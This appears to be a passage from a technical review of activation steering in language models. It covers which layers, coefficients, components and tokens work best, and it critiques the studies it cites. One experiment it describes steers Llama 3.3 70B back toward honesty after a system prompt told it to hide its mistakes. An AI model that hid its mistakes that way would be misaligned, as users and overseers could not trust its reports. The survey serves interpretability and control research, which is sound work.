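Panickssery and colleagues ran such a sweep for seven behaviours, with multipliers of +1 and −1 and 50 held-out multiple-choice questions for each behaviour. In a 32-layer model, that takes 22,400 answers. The test is quick because each answer is a single token, but a sweep with long written answers would take much more compute. This is probably why most published sweeps use multiple-choice scores.

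### Broad behaviours

In Llama 2 7B Chat, steering had the strongest effect on all seven behaviours at or near layer 13, a fractional depth of 0.42. In the 13B version, which has 40 layers, the best layer was usually 14 or 15, a fractional depth of 0.36 to 0.38.

*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extended the sweep to the 70-billion-parameter model, but only for refusal. In all three model sizes, steering worked best about 40% of the way through the layers. The best layers for increasing and reducing refusal were two layers apart in the smallest model, one apart in the next and the same in the largest. Ali and colleagues suggest that features may be more distinct in models with more layers, but such small differences, for a single behaviour, could easily be due to chance.

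The largest effect that steering achieved also shrank with model size. Ali and colleagues fitted this curve, where x is the number of parameters in billions:

peak effect = 0.081 + 2.4 × exp(−0.42x)

It gives peak effects of about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three models. A curve with three adjustable constants can fit many sets of three points exactly, so the fit is little evidence of a general law. The researchers also did not match relative steering strength across models, so the larger models may simply have received weaker steering.

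Raj searched four models more thoroughly, using the same seven behaviours as Panickssery and colleagues. He first tested every layer with coefficients of +1 and −1 and found the layer where the two scores differed most. He then tested that layer and the four layers on each side of it with nine coefficients from −2 to 2. For each layer, he added the largest increase in the behaviour to the largest reduction, then chose the layer with the highest total.

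| Model | Layers in model | Chosen layers | Fractional depth | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 11–13 | 0.35–0.42 | 13 (5 of 7 behaviours) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12–16 | 0.39–0.52 | 13 (4 of 7) |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 13–15 | 0.42–0.48 | 13 (6 of 7) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 17–19 | 0.63–0.70 | 18 (5 of 7) |

In the three 32-layer models, layer 13, at a relative depth of 0.42, worked best in 15 of the 21 searches. The best layers in Qwen2.5 were deeper, at 17 to 19, so steering at the same relative depth (layer 11) would be six to eight layers too early. The choice of behaviour mattered less than the choice of model, since the best layers for all seven behaviours lay within a band of five layers or fewer in every model.

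Raj chose layers for their effect on behaviour and measured capability only afterwards, so another layer might offer a better trade-off between the two, even if steering there cannot change behaviour as much.

A layer sweep normally changes both the layer the vector is taken from and the layer it is added to. To separate the two, Panickssery and colleagues took vectors from layer 13 of Llama 2 7B and added them at other layers. The vectors still worked, and at some earlier layers they had more effect than at layer 13. The effect dropped steeply around layer 17.

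The effect may be stronger at earlier layers because the added vectors were larger relative to the activations there. The researchers kept each vector the same length at every layer where they added it, but activations are shorter in earlier layers. The sudden drop is harder to explain this way, unless activation lengths jump at the same point.

### Targets that favour other layers

Turner and colleagues found a much earlier peak for the topic of weddings. They subtracted GPT-2-XL's activations for a space character from those for "weddings" and added the result, with a coefficient of 1, to the activations for the prompt "I went up to my friend and said". The vector worked at the first layer, became more effective up to layer 6 of 48 (a fractional depth of about 0.13), and became less effective after that. At layer 6, more than 90% of the continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about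 2% without steering.

The "Love" vector also worked best at layer 6, while a vector for conspiracy theories worked better at layer 23. Turner and colleagues suggest that the best layer depends on how abstract the target is. That is plausible, but they usually searched only between layers 6 and 24, so both layers are near the ends of that range.

Control over the output language seems to depend most on the early and late layers. In *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) computed a model's average activations on the same texts in many languages. They subtracted the average over all languages from each language's average to get a vector for that language. When they added these vectors at every layer of Qwen2.5 7B, 90.5% of the lines in its answers were in the right language. They then left out one layer at a time. Omitting layer 1 or 2 did the most harm, and omitting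 a layer between 22 and 27 did more harm than omitting one in the middle.

This experiment measures what a layer contributes when the model still receives the vectors at all the others, so a middle layer might look unimportant only because its neighbours supply nearly the same push. Sterz and colleagues gave the added vectors the same length at every layer. Since activations grow with depth, the first layers probably received the strongest push relative to the activation, which may partly explain why they mattered most. This objection applies less to the late layers, which mattered even though their relative push was probably among the weakest.

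The evidence for an early peak is weaker for memorisation and reasoning, which Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) studied in *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*. Their vector is the average activation on prompts that call for reasoning minus the average on prompts that call for recall. They steered in both directions, with coefficients of 0.1 and −0.1, at every other layer from layer 3 onward, and tested the models on questions about idioms. They chose the best layer separately for each language and task. Layer 3 was the most common choice in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, and the median best layer was 3 or 4 in Llama and 7 in Qwen.

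Layer 3 was also the earliest layer tested, so the results cannot show whether gains peak there. Average gains at the best layer were only 0.36 to 0.44 percentage points in Llama and 0.40 to 0.78 in Qwen. Most of the languages had about 100 idioms, so one extra correct answer could raise accuracy by half a point or more. Steering toward reasoning and steering toward memorisation gave similar gains, although they push the model in opposite directions. Picking the best of 15 or more layers from noisy scores could produce the same result. In many cases even the best layer left accuracy unchanged, so several layers probably tied, and a search that keeps the first of them would return layer 3.

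Steering at the worst layer lowered accuracy by 0.88 points on average, and by 6.67 points in one case. This is more than the typical gain at the best layer, so a badly chosen layer may do real harm.

For grammar, the useful layers run from near the middle almost to the end. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, steered a model's choice between sentences such as "Sam sent Ann a letter" and "Sam sent a letter to Ann". They averaged the activations at the verb in texts that repeated one of the two structures, then added this average at the verb of a new sentence.

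One study tested steering at six layers of Llama 2 13B, using a vector for each of two grammatical structures. At layer 10 of 40, both vectors could move the model's preference in the same direction, so steering failed. From layer 15 onward, each vector raised the preference for its own structure for all 22 verbs tested. Two Llama 3 models behaved similarly.

CAA also worked well at layer 15 in the same model. But Zhou and colleagues' vectors remained effective late in the network, whereas the effect of the transplanted CAA vectors fell steeply around the middle. Steering strength may explain part of this difference. Zhou and colleagues added an average activation rather than a difference between two averages, so the added vector should have been nearly as long as the activation itself at every layer. The late layers therefore received much stronger steering, relative to their activations,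 than they would in a typical sweep.

### Why one coefficient can pick the wrong layer

The best coefficient often changes with the layer. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, showed this with a grid search on Llama 2 7B Chat. They tried 14 coefficients, from 0.5 to 300, at each of eight layers, both adding and subtracting the vector. They rejected a setting if more than 5% of the outputs were not valid answers, or if the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the questions. Layers 10 and 15 worked best, and the table gives the coefficients selected for them.

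| Behaviour | Adding, layer 10 | Adding, layer 15 | Subtracting, layer 10 | Subtracting, layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 | −1 |
| Anti-immigration views | 3 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Myopia (preferring quick rewards) | 10 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Wealth-seeking | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Sycophancy | 1 | 2 | −20 | −5 |

In this study, five of the ten chosen coefficients were larger at layer 10 than at layer 15, four were the same and one was smaller. Steering did change myopia, and the coefficient for increasing it was five times as large at layer 10. The coefficient for reducing sycophancy was −20 at layer 10 and −5 at layer 15, but this is a weaker example because steering had a negligible effect on sycophancy, so the coefficients may have been chosen from settings that did almost nothing.

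A fixed coefficient α therefore tests different layers at different relative strengths η, because the lengths of the steering vector and the activation both change with depth. In an invented example, the steering vector has length 2 at an early layer and 8 at a later one, and the activations have lengths 20 and 40. Suppose that both layers respond identically to η, with the behaviour increasing until η reaches 0.4 and decreasing beyond that.

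With α = 1, η is 0.1 at the early layer and 0.2 at the later one, so the later layer looks better. With α = 4, the early layer is at its peak, with η at 0.4, and the later layer is past its peak, with η at 0.8. The early layer would now look better in the sweep, although neither layer is better than the other.

This problem could affect the wedding result. Turner and colleagues found that the length of their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, relative to the activations, decreased from the early layers to the later ones. If the wedding vector behaved the same way, the intervention was strongest at the early layers, where the peak also occurred. Panickssery and colleagues warn that their own sweep could have been skewed in the same way, because they kept the natural differences in vector length between layers and used one multiplier for every layer.

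Raj's second stage reduces the problem by trying several coefficients at each layer, but doesn't eliminate it. He chose the nine layers to test using a fixed coefficient, and he never tried a coefficient below −2 or above 2.

Side effects were largest at a depth of 0.42 even though he used the same η at every depth, so an equal relative push can have more influence near the middle. This suggests that differences in steering strength don't fully explain the middle peak.

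A fairer sweep compares layers at the same level of damage to the model's other abilities. Van der Weij and colleagues did this when they tried to make a model worse at predicting code without making it worse at predicting ordinary text. For each layer, they plotted accuracy on code against accuracy on text as the coefficient increased. These plots show which layer removes the most coding ability for a given loss on text, whatever the coefficients were. At layer 15, for example, one setting left the model with 60% of its original accuracy on code and 80% on text. Steering reduced coding ability more than text prediction at most layers, but at layer 0 it reduced text prediction more.

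### How far does "use the middle layers" hold?

The best evidence for the rule comes from multiple-choice tests of broad behaviours in Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The agreement between studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because their methods and data overlap. Raj and Ali and colleagues used the same method as Panickssery and colleagues and some or all of the same data. Van der Weij and colleagues used a similar method and drew several of their behaviours from the same collection of questions. Part of the agreement could come from the way these vectors encode a choice between two answers. These sweeps do not show whether the same layers would be best for long written answers.

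For a broad behaviour in an unfamiliar model, searching the layers between 30% and 75% of the way through the network is safer than picking a single middle layer. That range would have included the best layer in all 28 of Raj's searches. For a simple topic, the search should also cover the early layers, where the wedding vector worked best. For grammar, it should extend to later layers, and for output language, it should include both ends of the network.

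## Why does depth matter, and can a good layer be predicted?

The usual explanation for why steering works best near the middle layers is that early layers do not yet represent the concept well, so they give poor steering vectors, while late layers leave too little computation for the intervention to change more than the next few words. Both claims have some support for broad behaviours, but neither holds for every target. Several tests that predict a good layer with little compute can narrow the search, but none yet replaces steering at a range of layers and comparing the results.

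### Early layers

To see where Llama 2 starts to distinguish behaviours, Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations at the answer letters of their paired examples along the two directions in which they varied most. The points always formed separate groups for "A" and "B", because the letters are different tokens. Separate groups for the two behaviours appeared only about a third of the way through the layers, often abruptly. In the 7B chat model, the refusal examples were not clearly separated by behaviour at layer 9 but were visibly separated at layer 10, three layers before the best layer for steering.

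This helps to explain why a vector computed at a very early layer would be poor, but not why adding a good vector there would fail. The residual stream carries a vector added early forward to the layers that can use it, which is probably why the vectors from layer 13 also worked when added at earlier layers. The layer where the vector is added therefore does not have to represent the behaviour yet.

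An early intervention has to pass through more layers that might cancel it. *Stories in Space* (2026) first steered at a single layer, chosen because linear classifiers could read the relevant concepts well there. The effect disappeared within a few layers and the model's behaviour did not change. When the paper steered at a range of layers instead, the effect lasted to the output.

### Late layers

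A vector added after the last layer directly changes only the scores for the next token, so it can affect the rest of the answer only through the tokens the model picks. That may be enough when the target is a choice between words, which could be why the grammar vectors of Zhou and colleagues still worked late in the network. It is less likely to be enough for behaviour such as sycophancy, which depends on the content of the whole answer.

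Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, give some of the clearest evidence that late steering can fail. They steered Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, a 28-layer model that accepts text, audio and images, toward joy, anger and sadness. Steering worked best at layers 17 to 20 and had almost no effect at layers 0 to 5 or 25 to 27. The relative strength was the same at every layer, so it cannot explain the difference.

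Wang and colleagues then used the logit lens to find the layer at which the model's prediction settles on an emotional word. The logit lens takes an activation from an intermediate layer and applies the model's final step, which turns activations into token scores. This shows which token the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. Up to layer 22, the word for the target emotion typically ranked around ten-thousandth in the vocabulary, and at layer 23 it jumped to first or second. They conclude that steering has to act before the prediction settles. The timing is consistent with this, but they did not test whether making the prediction settle later would also extend the range of layers where steering works.

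Sparse-autoencoder features for refusal also became harder to steer with late in the network. *Look Before You Steer* found that in Gemma 2 9B, 73 of 75 features at layer 20 could raise the refusal rate by ten percentage points within the tested strengths, compared with 54 of 100 at layer 36 of 42.

### Reading a concept is different from steering it

A linear classifier, or probe, trained at each layer shows how accurately positive and negative examples of a concept can be told apart there. Steering also requires later layers to respond to the difference between those examples, which probe accuracy doesn't measure, so the layer with the most accurate probe may not be the best one to steer.

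The difference that best separates positive from negative examples may not be the largest one. Suppose activations have two entries. Positive and negative examples differ by 4 on the first entry, which has a standard deviation of 4 within each group, and by 1 on the second, which has a standard deviation of 0.5. The second entry separates the groups better because it is less noisy. The standard formula for the best linear classifier divides each difference by the variance, which gives weights of 4/16 = 0.25 and 1/0.25 = 4. Steering along the classifier's direction would therefore barely change the first entry, even though the concept changes that entry more.

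Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They computed a range of directions,

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ × (difference of means)

where Σ describes how the activations vary within each group and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction suited to classification, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. They compared all directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

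The directions that classified best ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference of means. But they had only 21% to 64% of the difference of means' effect when used to steer toward truthful answers. Directions closer to the difference of means steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, the best classifier steered about as well as the difference of means.

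The best layers for probing and steering can differ too. Wang and colleagues compared them in three models.

| Model | Layers | Best for probing | Best for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 (depth 1.00) | 20 (0.74) |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) |

Their headline result was that steering was 26 times as effective away from the best probing layer. This overstates the importance of depth because it compares steering at four layers with steering at one. Comparing single layers gave a ratio of about seven. The MiniCPM result is also doubtful, since steering that model toward joy at four layers had no clear effect.

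The distance between the peaks may also exaggerate the disagreement. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the probe had already reached 95% of its maximum accuracy at layer 20, where steering worked best. Accuracy and steering effect were moderately correlated across layers in all three models (0.36 to 0.55). A probe may therefore help rule out layers where the concept is hard to read, but once its accuracy levels off, small differences are little help in choosing where to steer.

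Results from speech-recognition models are just as mixed. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), the correlation between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was about zero for speaker sex in one model and 0.64 for speaker age in another.

### The Linear Accessibility Profile

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a test based on the model's own output step instead of a trained probe. The test, called the Linear Accessibility Profile (LAP), uses prompts with a one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of". Its main quantity is the accuracy of the logit lens at each layer:

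A(layer) = share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct answer first

The profile also includes the accuracy gained by training a small neural network to correct the activation before the output step. A large gain means that the layer contains the answer in a form that the output step cannot yet use. The last part of the profile is sensitivity, measured by how much a tiny random change to the activation changes the final scores. Billa uses the two accuracies to define three regimes.

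| Accuracy with the trained network | Accuracy of the logit lens | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The concept is absent, and no steering method works |
| High | Low | A difference of means fails, but SAE features or nonlinear methods might work |
| High | High | A difference of means works |

The logit lens should predict steering because the output step is roughly linear. Adding a vector to the activation changes the token scores by roughly the scores the vector would produce on its own. If those scores favour the target word, steering raises its probability. This reasoning covers only the direct path to the output, not the changes the vector causes in later layers.

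Billa tested the idea on five models (Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5) with 24 families of prompts, each with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". For each family, Billa steered with a difference-of-means vector and measured the rise in the target answer's probability. Across families, the highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect.

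Part of that correlation comes from families in which both numbers are close to zero. Among families with a peak accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia and Gemma but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. High accuracy does not guarantee effective steering. For odd and even numbers, accuracy reached 0.27 in Gemma, but steering raised the target's probability by less than one percentage point because the vector did not point toward the target word.

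Billa compared methods for choosing a layer on five more varied groups of prompts in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. The table shows how much steering raised the target's probability at the layer each method picked.

| Prompts | Best layer in a full sweep | Logit lens | Always layer 24 | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word forms | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
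| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Choosing the layer with the logit lens worked almost as well as the sweep, but always steering at layer 24, the second to last, did nearly as well as the logit lens. The good result for geography also depends on excluding the final layer, because otherwise the method selects layer 25, where steering had 0.1% of its best effect. The trained probe did badly on sequences because it was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect.

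In a demonstration with longer output, Billa steered prompts about London toward Paris. Steering Gemma 2 2B at layer 22, the layer selected with the logit lens, made it complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at layer 13, the middle of the network, left the completion unchanged. In OLMo 2 1B Instruct, steering likewise worked at layer 13 of 16 but not at layer 8. The demonstration shows that the middle can be a poor choice for a fact with a one-word answer. But Billa used a coefficient of 1 at both layers, so a larger one might have worked in the middle.

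The regimes fit broad behaviours less well. Billa traced logit-lens accuracy in four transformers, and it stayed at zero for the first 70% to 80% of the layers. Yet CAA vectors usually work best about 40% of the way through the layers. The vectors may work by changing what later layers compute, which the logit lens does not measure. The claim that no method can work before the model represents a concept is also too strong, because vectors from layer 13 of Llama 2 worked when applied at earlier layers.

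### Classifying the training examples

For refusal, Billa replaced logit-lens accuracy with a measure of how well the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, this separation correlated strongly with the steering effect across the eight layers tested (0.945). Separation was already 65% to 88% at layers 0 to 2, where steering did not help, and was 98.8% at the middle layer, where steering worked.

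*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar score to decide which layers to steer. It uses each layer's vector to classify the examples the vector came from, and keeps the layers with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.7. Raising the threshold beyond about 0.8 made steering less effective, probably because too few layers remained. The score is therefore useful for excluding poor layers, but this result does not show that the highest-scoring layer is the best one to steer.

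This approach suits broad behaviours better than the LAP does because it does not need a one-word answer. But like any probe, it measures whether the examples differ, not whether the model uses the difference.

### Output scores for SAE features

With sparse autoencoders, the choice of layer is tied to the choice of feature. Researchers often pick features by the text that activates them, but *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that picking the features most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes a feature's response to the input from its effect on the output.

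They first apply the logit lens to the feature's direction and take the 20 tokens with the highest scores. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on this list. For the output score, they run the model on "In my experience," with and without amplifying the feature, and calculate

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

for the highest-ranked token on the list. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it.

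In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, input scores were high mainly in the first half of the network and output scores in the last third. Features in between usually scored low on both. A layer-8 feature for "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero, and strong steering with it produced "school school school". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

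Keeping only features with output scores above 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens in each generated text from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. This test is partly circular because the output score uses the same list of tokens. AxBench is a better test because it also rates fluency and instruction following. Discarding features with output scores below 0.1 raised the AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. These are gains of 86% and 21%. Arad and colleagues report a larger, two- to threefold improvement, but they use lower, previously published scores as the baseline. The filter also removes the concepts attached to the discarded features, so the remaining concepts may simply be easier to steer.

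Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found a smaller benefit from filtering features by output score. They first matched features to topics using the tags on Stack Exchange posts. Removing the filter made steering only modestly worse, so output scores may add little when the features already match their topics well.

*Look Before You Steer* found that autoencoder features whose directions resemble those of many other features tend to need less steering strength, perhaps because steering along one direction also steers along the similar ones. The rank correlation between this similarity and the strength needed was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and weaker, at −0.33, at layer 36. The similarity can be measured before any steering, but like the output score, it helps more in choosing between features than between layers.

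### Can a prediction replace a sweep?

A useful predictor should choose better layers than a simple rule does. In Gemma, the logit lens did only slightly better than always using the second-to-last layer. For broad behaviours, the simple rule to compare against is a fixed depth of about 0.42. That depth was too early for Raj's Qwen2.5 model, so a predictor could help, but none of the studies above tests one against that rule.

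Wang and colleagues tried to predict the best layer from probe accuracy and the number of layers remaining:

steering effect ∝ max(0, probe accuracy − θ) × max(0, layers remaining − τ)

The formula's predicted peak was correct for Qwen2.5-Omni, one layer off for Phi-4 and nine layers off for MiniCPM. The two close predictions are weak evidence that the formula works, because its two thresholds, θ and τ, were fitted separately for each model. Fitting the thresholds also required the results of the sweep that the formula was meant to replace.

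Prediction works best when the target has a one-word answer. The logit lens needs only one run of the model per prompt, and Billa estimates that it takes about 30 times less compute than a sweep of a 32-layer model. It can also identify concepts that a difference-of-means vector is unlikely to steer at any layer. For broad behaviours, a classification score can rule out layers where the examples do not separate, but finding the best remaining layer still requires steering at those layers.

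## At which tokens and in which components should the vector be added?

Besides the layer, the user has to choose a component within it and the tokens that receive the vector. The residual stream is a reasonable default component, and steering individual attention heads is less different from steering the residual stream than it seems. The choice of tokens matters more. Adding the vector at only a few tokens near the end of the prompt often changes behaviour almost as much as adding it at every token, and does much less harm to the model's other abilities.

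### What a vector in the residual stream affects

The vector is usually added to the residual stream, where it affects everything the later layers compute. An attention head turns each token's activation into three smaller vectors: a query, a key and a value. How well the current token's query matches another token's key determines how much weight that token gets, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values. A vector added to the residual stream can therefore change which tokens a head attends to, what information it takes from them, and what the feed-forward components compute. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) contrasts this with adding a vector only to the queries, which changes a layer's attention scores by an amount that can be calculated with a simple formula.

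*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traced the effect of refusal vectors through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. The most important connections led mainly to attention values, feed-forward components and the final output step, rather than to queries or keys. Steering toward refusal therefore seems to change the information that attention heads pass on more than which tokens they attend to.

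*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that, near the end of the network, vectors that improve mathematical reasoning worked as well when added after a layer's attention component as when added before it. Either the vector bypasses attention or many attention heads each contribute a little, but the experiment does not show which.

### Inference-Time Intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered individual heads instead. They wanted to make LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model, more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Classifiers trained on the model's activations told true answers from false ones far more reliably than the model answered the questions, with a gap of about 40 percentage points. The researchers therefore looked for the heads that carried this information. Their method, ITI, has four steps:

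1. Run the model on 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, each labelled true or false, and record every head's output at the last token.
2. Train a linear probe for each head on four-fifths of the pairs and measure its accuracy on the rest.
3. Keep the K heads with the most accurate probes.
4. While the model writes, push the output of each chosen head toward truth at every new token.

Many of the probes did no better than chance. The best one, for a head in layer 14, was 83.3% accurate. The size of each push depends on how much the head's output normally varies:

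a′ = a + α σ θ

Here a is the head's output, θ is a vector of length 1 that points from false answers toward true ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ. Li and colleagues settled on K = 48 and α = 15. This shifts each chosen head's output by 15 standard deviations along θ, far outside its usual range, but affects fewer than 5% of the model's 1,024 heads.

The model multiplies each head's output by a matrix Q and adds the results to the residual stream. In each layer, the intervention therefore adds

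α × Σ Q σ θ

where the sum runs over the chosen heads. This is the same vector at every steered token. ITI is thus equivalent to adding one fixed vector per layer to the residual stream, between the attention and feed-forward components. Its main contribution is a way of choosing the directions and the layers.

Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative, and the main score is the product of the two rates. In Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA 7B, ITI raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1%. Li and colleagues describe this as a gain in truthfulness, and the share of true answers alone rose by a similar amount, from 32.7% to 66.6%. In LLaMA 7B, accuracy on MMLU also rose, from 35.7% to 40.2%. But Alpaca's cross-entropy on ordinary web text rose by 0.36, a 43% increase in perplexity.

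Stronger steering also makes the model less helpful. As α increases, the model replies "I have no comment" more often, which counts as true but tells the user nothing, so the combined score rises and then falls. In Vicuna, another instruction-tuned LLaMA model, the share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but judging by the scores, the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. Li and colleagues advise users to set α by trial and error, based on how much they mind untrue answers compared with unhelpful ones.

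They also tested whether selecting heads helps. LLaMA 7B had a combined score of 30.5% without steering. Steering the selected heads raised it to 42.3%, while steering all heads raised it to only 35.4%. But each method used its own best strength, and cross-entropy rose by 0.25 with the selected heads and by only 0.03 with all heads. The comparison therefore shows that selecting heads allows a larger gain, but it doesn't show whether selection does less damage for the same gain.

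### One layer or several?

ITI intervenes in every layer that contains any of the 48 heads. Researchers who steer whole layer outputs usually choose either the single best layer or every layer, according to *DISCO* (2025). *Where to Steer* (2026) favours a single layer because it takes less compute, leaves fewer settings to choose and avoids interactions between interventions.

Those interactions arise because the residual stream is a running sum. Suppose the user adds a vector of length 2 at each of five neighbouring layers, where activations have length 20, so each vector has a relative strength η of 0.1. After the fifth layer, the stream contains all five vectors, unless the layers in between have cancelled or amplified them. If they point in the same direction, their total length is 10 and η is 0.5. If they are perpendicular to one another, the total length is 2 × √5, or about 4.5, and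 η is 0.22. A coefficient that works at one layer can therefore be far too strong at five.

Difference-of-means vectors from neighbouring layers are likely to overlap. Each layer's activation contains the previous layer's activation, so the vector measured at layer 14 includes the difference present at layer 13. Adding both vectors adds the shared part twice.

Training the vectors for all layers together can avoid this double counting. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), vectors trained together could share the effect among the layers, and they were nearly perpendicular to vectors trained to work alone. A vector made for one layer may therefore work poorly when combined with vectors at other layers.

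Experimental results on steering all layers are mixed. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, PSR at all layers produced more of the concept and reduced fluency less than PSR at one layer. *First-Order Steering* (2026), which derives steering vectors from the weight changes made by fine-tuning, found that steering all layers helped in some models but not in others.

*Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples in which steering all layers works worse than steering a few, and others in which it works better. In one, steering all 32 layers raised the probability of the target answer only from 12% to 13%, while steering three layers chosen for that input raised it to 56%. In another, steering all layers raised it from about 0% to 100%, while steering three layers raised it only to 53%. Single examples cannot show which approach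 is better on average. A fair test would also search for the best strength separately for each set of layers, so that differences in total steering strength do not determine the result.

### Prompt tokens and generated tokens

A steered token influences later tokens through attention. The software stores each token's keys and values in the KV cache and reuses them for every later token. Steering a prompt token at layer 15 changes its keys and values in the layers after that, and later tokens can attend to the changed versions. Steering the prompt therefore affects the answer even if the user doesn't steer the generated tokens.

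*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* measured how much the prompt contributes in Llama 3.3 70B. System prompts told the model to hide its mistakes or to be dismissive toward upset users, and the researchers steered it back toward honesty or compassion. The table gives the results for a fixed vector, added at the same layer and strength regardless of which tokens received it. Scores run from 0 to 100.

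| Tokens steered | Honesty | Coherence (honesty test) | Compassion | Coherence (compassion test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Generated tokens only | 38 | 91 | 62 | 93 |
| Prompt and generated tokens | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |

Steering the prompt tokens as well as the generated ones more than tripled the gain in honesty and reduced coherence only slightly. The prompt may matter more than usual here because it contains the instruction to lie, which steering may weaken. Steering more tokens also increases the total amount of steering, so steering the generated tokens more strongly might have produced some of the extra gain.

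### Prefix steering

*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) tests how soon steering can stop. Its method, prefix steering, steers a fixed number of tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt. If that number is one, it steers only the last prompt token.

They first varied the duration of steering in OLMo 3 7B, which they steered to refuse harmful requests from HarmBench. They used the same layer and the same difference-of-means vector for every duration, and measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For each duration, they tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average activation length and chose the one that gave the most refusal on a tuning set while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered capability score.

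Steering only a short prefix kept most of the control that full steering achieved and preserved more of the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro. Increasing the steering strength partly made up for a shorter prefix, but with full steering it increased refusal only slightly and reduced capability substantially.

Zhu and Zhu then tested prefixes of one and five tokens on four OLMo 3 and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The five tasks were refusal, positive sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a maths problem. Short prefixes often balanced control and capability better than full steering, although full steering sometimes gave the strongest control.

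The search for strengths may favour short prefixes. Full steering adds the vector at every new token, so its best strength could easily lie between 0.1 and 1, where Zhu and Zhu tested no values. The 80% limit is also loose, because it allows the selection rule to accept a setting that loses nearly a fifth of the capability score for slightly more control. A finer search under a stricter limit would probably narrow the gap but is unlikely to close it, since adding the vector at one token directly changes so little of the model's later computation.

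### Why can a brief push last?

Steering a single token can affect the rest of the response, partly because the model continues from the words it has already produced. When Zhu and Zhu steered the last token of a request for drug-synthesis instructions, the model's first word was "Sorry", which naturally leads to a refusal. The steered token's changed keys and values also stay in the KV cache, where they are available to every later token.

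Steering a single stored token can have a large effect. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, steering one existing token can change a head's output in exactly the same way as adding a token to the prompt. In an invented example with single numbers in place of vectors, the last prompt token has an unnormalized attention weight of 3 and a value of 2, and an extra instruction token has a weight of 1 and a value of 6. Together they contribute 3 × 2 + 1 × 6 = 12 to the weighted sum and 4 to the total weight. Steering the last token has the same effect without the extra token if it changes the last token's weight to 4 and its value to 3, since 4 × 3 is also 12.

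The proof covers one attention head in one layer, with all other activations held fixed, and the required vector depends on the prompt. It therefore shows that adding a vector at one token can act like an instruction, but it does not show that an ordinary steering vector does so.

The same analysis suggests how strong a one-token push should be. To imitate a push of strength λ on many tokens, it should have a strength of about

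β = λ × (total attention weight of the steered tokens) / (attention weight of the single token)

If ten steered tokens receive equal attention, steering only one of them requires ten times the strength to have the same effect on the attention output. In OLMo 3 7B, this strength reproduced the attention output of 128-token steering better than the others tested. It may not be the best strength to use, because closely matching full steering may also reproduce its damage.

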